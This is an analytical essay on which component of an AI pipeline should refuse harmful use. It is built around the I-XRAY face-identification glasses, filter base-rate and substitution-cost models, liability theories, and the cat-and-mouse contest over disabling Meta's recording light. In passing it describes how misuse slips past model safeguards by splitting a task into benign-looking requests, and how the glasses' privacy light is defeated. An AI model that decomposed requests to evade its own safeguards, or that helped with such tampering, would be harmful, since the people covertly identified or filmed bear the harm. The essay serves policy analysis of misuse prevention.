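# Which Layer of an AI Pipeline Should Refuse Harmful Use

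## How can harmless parts make a harmful tool?

I-XRAY is a system for identifying strangers on the street. Two Harvard engineering students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built it in 2024 from products that anyone could already buy or use: camera glasses, a face search engine, an AI language model and a public directory of home addresses. The wearer looks at someone, and if the lookups succeed, a phone shows that person's name, address, phone number and relatives. Nguyen says the project broke some companies' terms of service but no law.

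Makers of AI products often build in limits on harmful use. With I-XRAY, it is hard to say whose product should have had the limit, because every product involved did something ordinary. I-XRAY is a pipeline, a chain of separate tools in which each tool's output is the next one's input. The tools in a pipeline, called components, usually come from different companies that have no dealings with one another.

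### One face through the pipeline

Kashif Hoda was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later, Nguyen came back and asked whether Hoda was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda works in biotechnology, but he had once been a journalist and written on that subject. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that Hoda learned a month later that he was in a viral video.

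The camera in Nguyen's Meta Ray-Ban glasses recorded Hoda's face along with everything else in front of it. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) surveys research on such glasses as wayfinding aids for people with low vision and as equipment for ambulance crews and nursing schools. The camera takes the same picture of a man on a platform whether or not the wearer means to look him up.

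The glasses sent their video to Instagram as a livestream, a feature people use to show friends a concert. A program the students had written watched the stream and picked out faces. Instagram, which Meta also owns, carried footage of a station, and nothing in the footage showed how it would be used.

The faces went to PimEyes, a search engine that takes a photo of a face and returns web pages showing similar faces. People can use it to find out where their own pictures have ended up. PimEyes received a photo from a customer's account, and it could not tell from the photo whether the person in it had agreed to the search or what the customer would do with the links.

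The next component was a language model, a program like ChatGPT that reads and writes text. It received the contents of the web pages and a request to work out a name and an occupation. This is a routine request, which a librarian cataloguing old newspapers might make many times a day. The pages did not show that the search had begun with a face at a train station.

The name then went to a people-search site, which compiles addresses, phone numbers and relatives from public and commercial records. People use these sites to find lost cousins and old classmates, and a stalker's search looks the same as theirs. Finally, the students' own app displayed the results on a phone, as any messaging or contacts app might.

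The coding took four days, and the whole run took about a minute and a half. Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’* gives the same run time, while Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* gives just under two minutes. The system was neither instant nor reliable, though the video makes it look both. It worked on about a third of the people the students tried, and the captions got Hoda's name wrong. The Star doesn't give the number of people tried, so the fraction is a rough guide at most.

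Even the finished pipeline has uses that few people would want to forbid. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist who has to learn a hundred students' names every semester, said he would find the glasses useful. The builders suggested matching unidentified emergency patients to their medical records, or helping people with Alzheimer's recognise their families (Henkel and Kremer, 2024, *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*). So the harm depends on who is wearing the glasses and whom they are looking at, and doesn't follow simply from joining the parts. Most of the components have no information about who is on either side of the glasses.

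### Who knew what

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), lawyers who study AI supply chains, describe this split in knowledge in general terms in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how people will use them, while users know the use but not the weaknesses, so nobody has a complete picture. A risk may also come from the way several technologies interact rather than from any single maker's decision. Their main concern is regulated businesses such as banks, where the user at least has legal duties and a compliance department. I-XRAY is a starker case because the two people who understood the whole pipeline were the ones using it on strangers.

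The division of labour also shapes what makers think is their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they readily acknowledged possible harms but thought others in the chain had the duty to deal with them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer went on to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on that study for its point that people take responsibility for the component they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

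The companies behind I-XRAY's parts answered in much this way. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, wrote that the students' method would work with any camera, phone or recording device. PimEyes's director, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Context that the publishers of content are responsible for it, not the search engines that index it. Stone's statement is true, but the maker of almost any component could say something similar, and if every maker is excused on those grounds, none of them will refuse harmful use.

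Authorities sometimes hold one link in the chain accountable. The US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom, a phone carrier, $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The carrier was far removed from the software that makes a fake voice, but the regulator could identify and fine it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) cites the case in discussing how each step in a chain can obscure who is liable.

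### The five layers

A layer is a type of position in a pipeline. Sorting components by layer helps because companies in the same layer tend to have the same information and the same ways to refuse harmful use, whatever they sell.

| Layer | What belongs to it | In I-XRAY |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The physical device, with the software its maker builds into it | The camera glasses |
| Foundation model | A large general-purpose AI model that many products build on | The language model |
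| Hosted service | A tool that runs on its maker's computers, and that customers reach through a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) | The livestream platform and the face search engine |
| Application | The program that joins the parts and shows the user a result | The students' own software, including the phone display |
| Data source | The site or database that supplies the information | The people-search site, and the web pages that carried faces and names |

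Some of these placements are judgement calls. A people-search site is also a website that can monitor its visitors, but it counts here as a data source because it supplies records to the pipeline. PimEyes depends on photos from other people's sites and could also count as a data source. It counts here as a hosted service because its operator receives each search and can close a customer's account.

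The language model belongs to two layers, the foundation model and the hosted service through which most people use it. Any caution the developer trained into the foundation model stays with it wherever it runs, and the hosted service can monitor requests and cut off customers. An open-weight model has only the safeguards from training, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

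### Refusals, notices and missing features

A layer refuses when it declines to perform its step for a particular use or user. PimEyes refused when it closed the students' accounts, but the video was already public.

A safeguard, as used here, is any measure that prevents, deters or exposes misuse, including a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The wider definition also covers measures that only let people find out about misuse. For example, the small white light on Meta's glasses, which Hoda did not notice, shows bystanders that the camera is recording but does not stop it.

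Stone's reply to the students mentioned the light, which most other devices lack. That may be a fair point about covert filming, but it doesn't address a project about identifying people, because a bystander who sees the light can't tell from it whether someone is running a face search.

Leaving a feature out keeps a company from offering an easy, finished version to millions of customers, but it does not refuse anyone. Snap told Context that its Spectacles glasses did not use face recognition, and did not comment on whether it would let outside developers add it. Meta's glasses had no public face recognition feature in 2024 either, but I-XRAY did not need one because it needed only a picture from the glasses.

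"Never built" was not quite accurate for Meta even then, because the company had made an early prototype of face recognition glasses and held it back over legal and ethical concerns. In June 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) relayed a WIRED investigation that had found code for an unreleased identification feature in the glasses' companion app. The feature was apparently not switched on, but turning on a dormant feature takes a company far less effort than building one. Google's 2013 policy for its Glass headset was closer to a real refusal, because the company banned other developers' face recognition apps from the headset's app marketplace.

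Nguyen and Ardayfio told 404 Media, in *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, that they would not release their code. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes that they instead published a guide to removing oneself from the databases the project had used. The first version of their document also named the products involved, but they later withdrew that list, citing public security and privacy.

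Ardayfio defended the publicity by arguing that the people who might misuse such a tool are several orders of magnitude fewer than those who now know it is possible. The numbers may well be right, but they are a weak defense, because one stalker can do a great deal of damage and a viewer of the video is no safer until he or she has gone through the removal steps. Keeping the code private also offers little protection, since the work took two students four days and Ardayfio himself expected others to try to recreate it.

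### What was new in 2024

The chain itself was more than a decade old. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) reports work first presented in 2011, including a demonstration phone app. The app sent a photo of a face to a server to be compared with Facebook profile pictures. It then took the name from the best match, looked it up on people-search sites and displayed the results over the face on the screen.

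A related experiment on a college campus compared webcam pictures of consenting passers-by, taken over 93 sessions, with about 350,000 faces from the college's Facebook network. The software found a matching profile photo for 31% of the subjects, counting only matches on which three human graders agreed. That is close to I-XRAY's one in three, but the older system's task was easier because its subjects sat facing a camera and most of them belonged to the network it was searching.

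The glasses were not essential to I-XRAY. Nguyen and Ardayfio, the students who built it, wrote in *I-XRAY*, the document that accompanied their video, that any hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked, and that the system would be just as dangerous if smart glasses did not exist. Meta agrees with the students on this. The glasses did make the demonstration more alarming to watch, which presumably helped it spread.

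The 2011 researchers also had to gather the photos themselves, whereas by 2024 anyone could pay to use a face search engine that already covered much of the web. Their Facebook profiles came with names attached, but a face search returns links to whatever pages the face appears on, where the name may be in a caption, halfway down an article or missing. I-XRAY used a language model to read those pages, which a person previously had to do. Its builders said this made it unique, and that fully automatic extraction had not been possible with traditional methods alone. That claim is reasonable for arbitrary web pages, though the 2011 app could already extract information automatically from tidy profiles.

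Research on text alone gives an idea of how much labour the language model saves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed, to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task by calling other tools itself. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and when it offered a name, it was right nine times in ten. It cost one to four dollars a person. These users had linked their real names to their accounts, so they were easier targets than people who try to hide.

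A skilled investigator would also have spotted the clues, and the model mostly made the work cheaper. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that model providers can reliably block such work, because it breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks benign. Harmless parts can therefore combine into a harmful tool even within a single component, as separate requests from one user to one model.

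### The same structure in fraud and scraping

Voice cloning fraud combines services that each have millions of honest customers. One service turns a recording of someone's voice into a voice clone (synthetic speech that sounds like that person), a phone network carries the call to a relative, and a payment company moves the money. The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses from AI-related scams in 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Voice cloning was one of several methods used in those scams.

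Large-scale scraping is the automated copying of data from websites. Each page request would be unremarkable if it came from a visitor, and everyday software can store and sort the results. For one experiment, Acquisti and colleagues used an ordinary search engine to collect about 275,000 Facebook profile photos. They combined the photos with the names on the profiles to make a database for identifying members of a dating site who had used pseudonyms.

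## What does a layer need in order to refuse well?

Every supplier behind I-XRAY could in principle have refused its step. Whether that would have done any good depends on four conditions. The purpose of the step has to be visible at that layer. The misuser must not have an easy substitute, meaning another component that does the same step for about the same price. Refusing must not burden legitimate users much. And someone at that layer needs the means and a motive to refuse.

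A layer can partly meet these conditions, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. For example, the only supplier of a rare ingredient can do some good by refusing customers it doubts, even if it often misjudges them.

### Sight of the purpose

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a foundation model is badly placed to judge purpose. They made the case in their newsletter, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, and it has four premises:

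1. Whether a piece of AI output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it, and not on the output itself.
2. The model receives the request but not the surrounding circumstances, and a misuser can keep those from it.
3. A model that can't tell the harmful uses of an output from the harmless ones can only produce it for everybody or refuse it to everybody.
4. For most tasks, refusing everybody would cost far too much.

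They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to get them to click a harmful link. The email itself might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open a page. The harmful content is on the page, which the model never sees, so a model could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails.

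The argument applies even to a model that never breaks its own rules, because it would still write the email. Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, as a separate problem that developers may be able to fix. They make a similar point about disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading stories raised vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news accurately for someone who planned to add the misleading part later.

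I find their biology example weaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks concern ordinary bioengineering, so a model could be safe only by refusing the whole field. Some questions point more directly at a weapon, though, and refusing only those would help if the answers were hard to get elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the information is already on the internet, but this argument concerns the availability of substitutes rather than context.

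Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without any context. The essay originally listed nonconsensual sexual images too, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but added that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff, one that many developers make, while refusing all emails would be hard to justify. Their argument therefore depends largely on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would block. A layer without information about purpose must allow or refuse every request for a given task, and for some tasks refusing every request is acceptable.

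Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting. O'Keefe thinks that choosing between these levels takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either one don't help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that training models to refuse is not useless. They still differ on how many tasks are like the nudes example and how many are like the emails. I-XRAY's request to read some web pages and report a name is clearly like the emails.

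*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) divides the case for an AI system's safety into connected arguments at both levels. The argument about a general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from tests. The argument about the wider system covers the hazards of a particular use, with controls such as monitoring and human oversight. This suits a self-driving car, whose maker can be expected to write both arguments, but only the two students who built I-XRAY could have written the argument about that whole system.

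Testing models one at a time also misses misuse that combines several of them, even when each is safe by itself, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

A layer that can't see the purpose of a request could try to find out who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that many safety systems infer context from the request itself, and a misuser can make that context up. It proposes verifying users instead, by institutional affiliation or the kind of identity check banks use, and answering sensitive questions only for those with the right credentials.

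That should work fairly well for virology, where a job in a laboratory is decent evidence of a legitimate purpose. It would work less well for face search, because Nguyen and Ardayfio had an excellent institutional affiliation and a stalker can pass an identity check with a valid passport. The check leaves a record of who made the search, which may deter some people, but it doesn't show why they made it.

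### When harmful requests are rare

Partial sight of the purpose may still be of little use if nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that a hosted service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

The filter flags 80 harmful requests and about 4,000 harmless ones, and it misses the other 20 harmful requests. If the service refuses everything the filter flags, it turns away about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

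In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged requests that are harmful = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold, to 0.04%, would raise the share of flags that are correct from 2% to about 17%. A tenfold rise in the share of harmful requests would do the same. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about two-thirds of the original filter's flags would be correct. The same filter could therefore be nearly useless on a general chatbot but quite good on a specialised service that attracts people seeking to misuse it.

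A filter can beat chance only if harmful requests look at least somewhat different from harmless ones. If they look identical, any rule that flags 80% of the harmful requests will also flag 80% of the harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the rule will flag 800,000 requests, of which 80 are harmful. That is 1 in 10,000, the same share as before filtering. A photo of a stranger's face, sent to a search engine without explanation, comes close to this case.

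The service also has to decide what to do with a flagged request. The Laboratorium (2023), a blog, describes an economic model in which a platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. The platform can remove the item, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain.

In a simple version of the decision, let p now be the probability that this particular request is harmful, H the damage if it is harmful, V its value if it is harmless, and k the burden of investigating it. Refusing is better than allowing if pH is greater than (1 − p)V. If p is 2%, the damage must be more than 49 times the value for refusing to be better. Investigating is better than allowing if k is less than pH, and better than refusing if k is less than (1 − p)V.

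At $5 each, investigating all 4,080 flagged requests would cost $20,400, or $255 for each harmful one found. That is worth paying to prevent a stalking but not to prevent a spam email. However, this estimate holds only if an investigation reveals whether a request is harmful, and someone who looks at a photo of a face for ten minutes may learn nothing.

Looking at a customer's whole history is more promising. *AI as Normal Technology* says detecting misuse after the fact is far easier than building safety into a model, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and an actual attack may be evidence of intent.

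Suppose each account makes ten requests, and the service suspends any account with three or more flags. If the flags were independent, the filter above would lead to the suspension of more than 99.9% of accounts that made only harmful requests, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest accounts. Real results would be much worse, because the filter tends to repeat its errors on the same account. A fraud researcher who trips it once will probably trip it again. Suspension also comes after some of the damage is done, as it did when PimEyes closed the students' accounts. The maker of an open-weight model can't use this method, because it has no accounts to suspend.

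### The price of going elsewhere

A misuser who meets a refusal can try another supplier. Let c<sub>ij</sub> be the cost to the misuser of getting step i from supplier j, counting time and the risk of getting caught as well as money. A misuser who picks the cheapest supplier for every step pays

C = Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>

In words, take the lowest price for each step and add them up. Here are some invented prices for a pipeline like I-XRAY:

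| Step | Cheapest supplier | Next cheapest | Some other way, such as by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the face | $1 | $2 | $4 |
| Search for the face | $30 | $45 | $400 |
| Read the web pages | $2 | $3 | $20 |
| Find the address | $5 | $6 | $40 |

The whole pipeline costs $38. If the cheapest face search engine refuses, the misuser switches to the next cheapest, which raises the total by only $15, to $53. If the cheapest language model refuses, the total rises by $1. A refusal by a supplier that wasn't the cheapest adds nothing.

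The misuser's costs can rise much more when every supplier of a step refuses. If both face search engines refuse, the misuser has to search some other way, and the total rises to $408. If both language models refuse, the misuser reads the pages by hand, and the total is $56. At these prices, a refusal by the entire language model industry adds $18, barely more than a refusal by one face search company. If there were no other way to do a step, at any price, the pipeline would fail.

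Whether the extra cost prevents the harm depends on how much the misuser wants the result. Someone who would pay at most $50 to satisfy their curiosity gives up when the price reaches $53. An obsessed former partner who would pay $1,000 would still pay any total mentioned here. So refusals tend to stop casual misusers first and the most dangerous ones last.

Quality matters as well as price. If the second face search engine finds the right person half as often as the first, its $45 search effectively costs $90, so the first engine's refusal is worth more than the listed prices suggest.

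The formula leaves out some things that could matter in practice. It treats the steps as separate purchases, although an agent might do several at once. It also assumes that misusers know all the suppliers and that prices stay the same, but a refusal by the leading company may create a market for a less careful one. Nor does it account for people who have already downloaded an open-weight model, whose access no supplier can cut off.

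The same reasoning applies to releasing a new product. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. In the formula, a new product reduces the misuser's cost only if it is cheaper than everything already available for that step. They and their colleagues found that open-weight models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual sexual images. Those findings were about the models of the time, and the one about software flaws is the kind that goes out of date quickly.

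Meta's reply that any camera would have worked for I-XRAY is also an argument about substitutes. It is a good argument for cameras, but it would be a poor one from a company with only one or two competitors.

### The cost to legitimate users

A refusal can prevent a great deal of harm and still not be worth it. Each of the 4,000 wrongly flagged requests in the filter example might take a user a minute to rephrase, or might leave a blind person without a description of the room. Judging the filter therefore requires some idea of how much each false flag hurts the user, as well as how many there are.

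Checks burden users even when nobody is refused. If a million customers each spend two minutes proving their identity, the check takes more than 33,000 hours of their time and inconveniences perhaps a hundred misusers. Customers also hand over personal information. A woman who wants to find out whether a former partner has posted intimate pictures of her might reasonably hesitate to give a face search engine her passport as well as a photo of her face.

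American lawmakers and judges faced a similar problem with the early internet. Jonathan Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* credits them with worrying about collateral damage to innocent activity while still acting against unambiguous harm where they could. Zittrain argues that they managed both because of gatekeepers, mostly companies that carry, host or index other people's content. Regulators could ask those companies to deal with the worst material without redesigning the network for everybody.

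Doing nothing at a given layer also imposes a burden, often on people who never used the product. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of realistic fake images and video. Because anyone can now make them, realism no longer shows that a picture is authentic, and everybody has to learn new ways to judge what they see. A fair comparison includes both this kind of burden and the burden a refusal places on users.

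### Means and motive

It is fairly easy to tell whether a layer has the means to refuse. A hosted service can close accounts, while a company that sold a camera last year may have no further contact with the buyer. A layer's motive to refuse is harder to judge, because refusing a paying customer costs money and the benefit usually goes to a stranger.

A company may even have a reason to avoid testing whole pipelines for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when developers test a model by itself and find a problem, they can fix it and avoid bad press. If they tested whole pipelines, they might find misuse they couldn't prevent, and would then have to admit that they were knowingly releasing a model that could be used that way. Because developers would be better off not finding out, Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the testing.

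Legal scholars have found the same problem in companies' supervision of employees. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes work by Jennifer Arlen on firms that are liable for whatever their employees do wrong. Monitoring helps such a firm prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence that others can use against the firm. If the evidence is damaging enough, the firm may do better by not monitoring. One solution is to make the firm liable only when it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor. A face search company deciding whether to read its search logs would have much the same choice, although it would be monitoring customers rather than employees.

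*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite. To persuade developers to join a system of private oversight, it would protect those that participate from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) when users misuse their models. The protection would not cover duties under statutes such as consumer protection law. A weaker version would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This could work if the private overseers are strict, but if they are lax, the developer loses one of its main reasons to refuse anyone.

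### Three theories of where to put a safeguard

Computer scientists and lawyers had worked on versions of this problem long before anyone built I-XRAY. Three of their theories are especially useful, and they support refusal at different layers.

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which functions belong inside a communication network and which belong in the applications at either end. Their "end-to-end argument" is that some functions need the applications' knowledge to work completely and correctly, so a network can provide only an incomplete version of them by itself.

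Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The file can be damaged on the first disk, in either computer's memory, in the network or on the second disk. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers. The better method is for the receiving application to read the copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole contents) and compare it with the original's. If the checksums differ, the application tries again. Since it has to make this check anyway, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

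Programmers at MIT assumed that files would arrive intact because their network checked data on each hop between machines. But one machine occasionally swapped two bytes while it held the data between hops, where nothing checked it. The swaps damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand.

Saltzer and colleagues also warn that when a function is put in a shared lower layer, applications that don't need it still bear its overhead, and the layer may have too little information to do the job efficiently. Both warnings apply to refusals by cameras and foundation models. On this view, the application should refuse, because it is built for a particular use.

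In the file example, the application's builders want the file to arrive intact. But I-XRAY's builders made their application for the very purpose that was most visible at that layer. Rickard, in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, notes that Clark returned to the subject in 2000 and recognised that the internet now had many users, such as spammers, who might not have others' interests at heart.

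The 1984 paper recommends that applications do their own encryption, but it accepts that a network might also encrypt everything automatically to keep a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out exposed information. This suggests that a cruder safeguard at a lower layer can be worth having when the danger comes from the endpoint itself.

The target's own software may also be a more trustworthy place to refuse. The recipient of a phishing email has a mail program that can check the link, which the model that wrote the email never saw. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of bad web addresses the best defenses against phishing. But Hoda had no software of his own in the pipeline when someone looked him up as he stood on a platform.

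According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi held that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimise the total of accident losses and the costs of preventing, insuring and administering them. This leads to the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, which Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). As Lawfare explains it, when several parties might be able to prevent a harm, responsibility should usually go to the one that can do so at the least cost.

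"Least cost" doesn't mean the smallest bill for precautions. Suppose that a pipeline does $100,000 of harm a year, and that three companies could each do something about it:

| Company | Cost of its safeguard, including the cost to honest users | Harm prevented | Total cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | $5,000 | $2,000 | $103,000 |
| Language model developer | $60,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 |
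| Face search engine | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |

The camera maker has the cheapest safeguard, but the face search engine is the cheapest cost avoider because its safeguard leaves the lowest total of safeguard costs and remaining harm. The American judge Learned Hand's test for negligence leads to the same conclusion. Under this test, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is less than PL, the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. Only the face search engine's safeguard has a burden smaller than the expected harm it would prevent.

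Real figures of this kind are hard to get because no company in a pipeline can easily tell whether another could prevent the harm more cheaply. That makes it harder to decide who should be liable, which Reed and colleagues describe as the central regulatory question for AI supply chains.

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should punish people who neither commit deliberate wrongdoing nor chiefly profit from it but could have prevented it. Kraakman's gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who won't approve a company's books.

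Kraakman explains in a later survey that the strategy makes sense where penalties on wrongdoers are not enough. The gatekeeper must have something to withhold, and its assets and expertise also matter. When misconduct is intentional, success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around" honest gatekeepers by finding someone else who will help. In the formula above, this is the gap between the cheapest supplier and the next.

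*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) questions how often such a scheme can be justified. Gatekeeper liability supplements the direct liability of individuals and firms, so its supporters have to show that the combination deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on many complicated conditions. For I-XRAY, one alternative would be to punish people who identify strangers in order to harm them, but a person who is secretly looked up may never find out.

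Under the end-to-end argument, the application should refuse, because that is where the purpose is known. Under Kraakman's approach, the refusal should come from whichever step has the fewest willing suppliers, even if they know little about the purpose. The two differ mainly in what they assume about the user. The application is a sensible place for the safeguard if an honest developer builds a face search app and fails to foresee how a customer might abuse it. But if the developer is the misuser, as with a stalker who writes their own program, a supplier has to refuse.

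Calabresi's approach doesn't favour any layer in advance, and it could even put the burden on the potential victim. Nguyen and Ardayfio's guide to removing oneself from the databases does something like this. If removal takes an hour, it is an easy precaution for one worried person. A hundred million people would spend a hundred million hours on it, and most of them, like Hoda on the platform, would have no particular reason to think they needed it.

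## Has a safeguard built into the camera held up?

Meta's smart glasses have had a recording light since 2021, and people have been hiding it for much of that time. The light is a fair test of the hardware layer because Meta designs the device, controls its software and has strengthened the safeguard several times. It has stopped careless users and some determined ones. But until at least the summer of 2026, anyone willing to spend a little money could film without the light showing.

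The light on Meta's glasses only shows that the camera is recording. In 2023, Meta added a lockout that refuses to record if the glasses detect that something is blocking the light.

### Five years of repairs

The first model, Ray-Ban Stories, had a light 0.9 millimetres across and no lockout. Meta instead told owners that tampering with the light was against its terms of service. European privacy regulators criticised the light's small size, according to Carleton University. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes the 2023 model as having a 2-millimetre light, a more noticeable blink and the lockout. UploadVR's *Meta Is Improving Its Smart Glasses Privacy LED Tampering Detection* reports that every later model has also had a sensor for the lockout.

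The lockout dealt with the crudest way of hiding the light, but a small trade developed in more thorough methods. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who sold the modification to customers around the country. The altered glasses looked new and otherwise worked as before. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a Wired reporter found another seller on TikTok who charged $120.

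By June 2026 the journalist Joanna Stern had found advertisements for the service in 30 US states. BGR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have A Huge Privacy Problem, Thanks To Modders* reports that Stern hired a man to alter a pair, and that he had heard from eight or nine people in one day. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, found in June that Meta had not fixed the problem.

In July, Meta (2026) responded by announcing that the glasses would now disable the camera if they detected that someone had damaged or destroyed the light. Quartz (2026) reported that the update was mandatory and the shutdown permanent. At the end of the month, Engadget tested cheap, openly sold products and found that they still hid the light and were harder to detect than damage.

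A simpler gap was reported in August. CBS News published *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses raises privacy and consent* on August 21, and *Meta Glasses Users Are Getting Their Cameras Bricked After Tampering With LED* (Maxwell, 2026) says the CBS reporter had been able to film with the light hidden. Meta had written in July that covering the light automatically disabled the camera, which was not always true. Within a week of the CBS report, Meta was rolling out a fix. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) describes the gap fairly, since exploiting it took no tools or technical skill.

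On September 1, Meta disclosed that it had permanently disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs of its smart glasses. Alex Himel, the Meta vice president in charge of the glasses, called the contest "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and added, "I don't think we'll ever be done" (Capelouto, 2026, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*). *Meta Claims to Have Bricked Thousands of Smart Glasses* (PetaPixel, 2026) reported that some people online already said they could still record without the light.

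Meta could make these repairs only because its glasses stay connected to the company after they are sold. Most camera makers can't change a device after the sale, so on their cameras the first workaround would have kept working for the life of the device. In this respect the glasses are more like a hosted service than an ordinary camera.

Meta also uses its own hosted services to protect the light. It removes advertisements and posts that offer tampering services, and it takes legal action against sellers, including those who advertise elsewhere. Maxwell reports that it has also taken down thousands of posts tied to harassment, pranks and "pickup artist" videos. Removing the videos may do as much good as protecting the light, because many of the people who make them film strangers to get an audience, but it would not stop stalkers, who don't want one.

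Legislators may add penalties for tampering. PPC Land describes a US state bill, introduced in February 2026, that would make it a crime to disable the indicator light on a wearable recording device used inside a place of business, or to sell the technology for doing so. Repeat violations would carry penalties of up to $10,000.

### What "fewer than one in 1,000" measures

Meta says fewer than one in 1,000 of its glasses are involved, but reports differ on what that figure means. Capelouto describes it as Meta's estimate of the share of all glasses ever sold whose lights have been tampered with. Maxwell, following Business Insider, describes it as the share of pairs subject to enforcement. Meta sold about 7 million pairs in 2025, and one in 1,000 of those would be 7,000, which is consistent with the "thousands" of disabled cameras.

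Under either description, Meta can directly count only the tampering it detects. If someone hides the light and the glasses fail to register it, Meta counts that pair as untampered, so its total is too low. A better detector could also raise the count even in a year when misuse was falling. Before July 2026, when the glasses had no check for a destroyed light, a count of disabled cameras would have missed the entire $60 trade.

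The figure also doesn't measure how many people are filmed covertly. Suppose the wearers of 7,000 altered glasses, a tenth of a percent of one year's sales, each film ten strangers a week (the ten is invented). They would make more than 3.6 million recordings in a year. Wearers of unaltered glasses add to the total whenever the person they film doesn't notice the light.

One in 1,000 does suggest that the lockout affects very few owners. But permanently disabling a camera is a harsh response to a false alarm, and some lights presumably break when people drop their glasses. If the glasses wrongly detected tampering in one pair in 10,000, then 700 of 7 million owners would lose their cameras by mistake, a tenth of the 7,000.

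The evidence that the July update put people off is somewhat better. CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* reports Meta's claim that companies selling tampering services had shut down because the camera now deactivates. PetaPixel found a Reddit user who said he filmed people without their consent and who was complaining about the latest update and asking for another way around it. This is to be expected, because a customer who used to risk $60 now risks the camera on glasses that cost several hundred dollars. However, the claim about the closures is Meta's own, and some of those customers may have bought something cheaper that the glasses did not detect.

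### What the light can do at best

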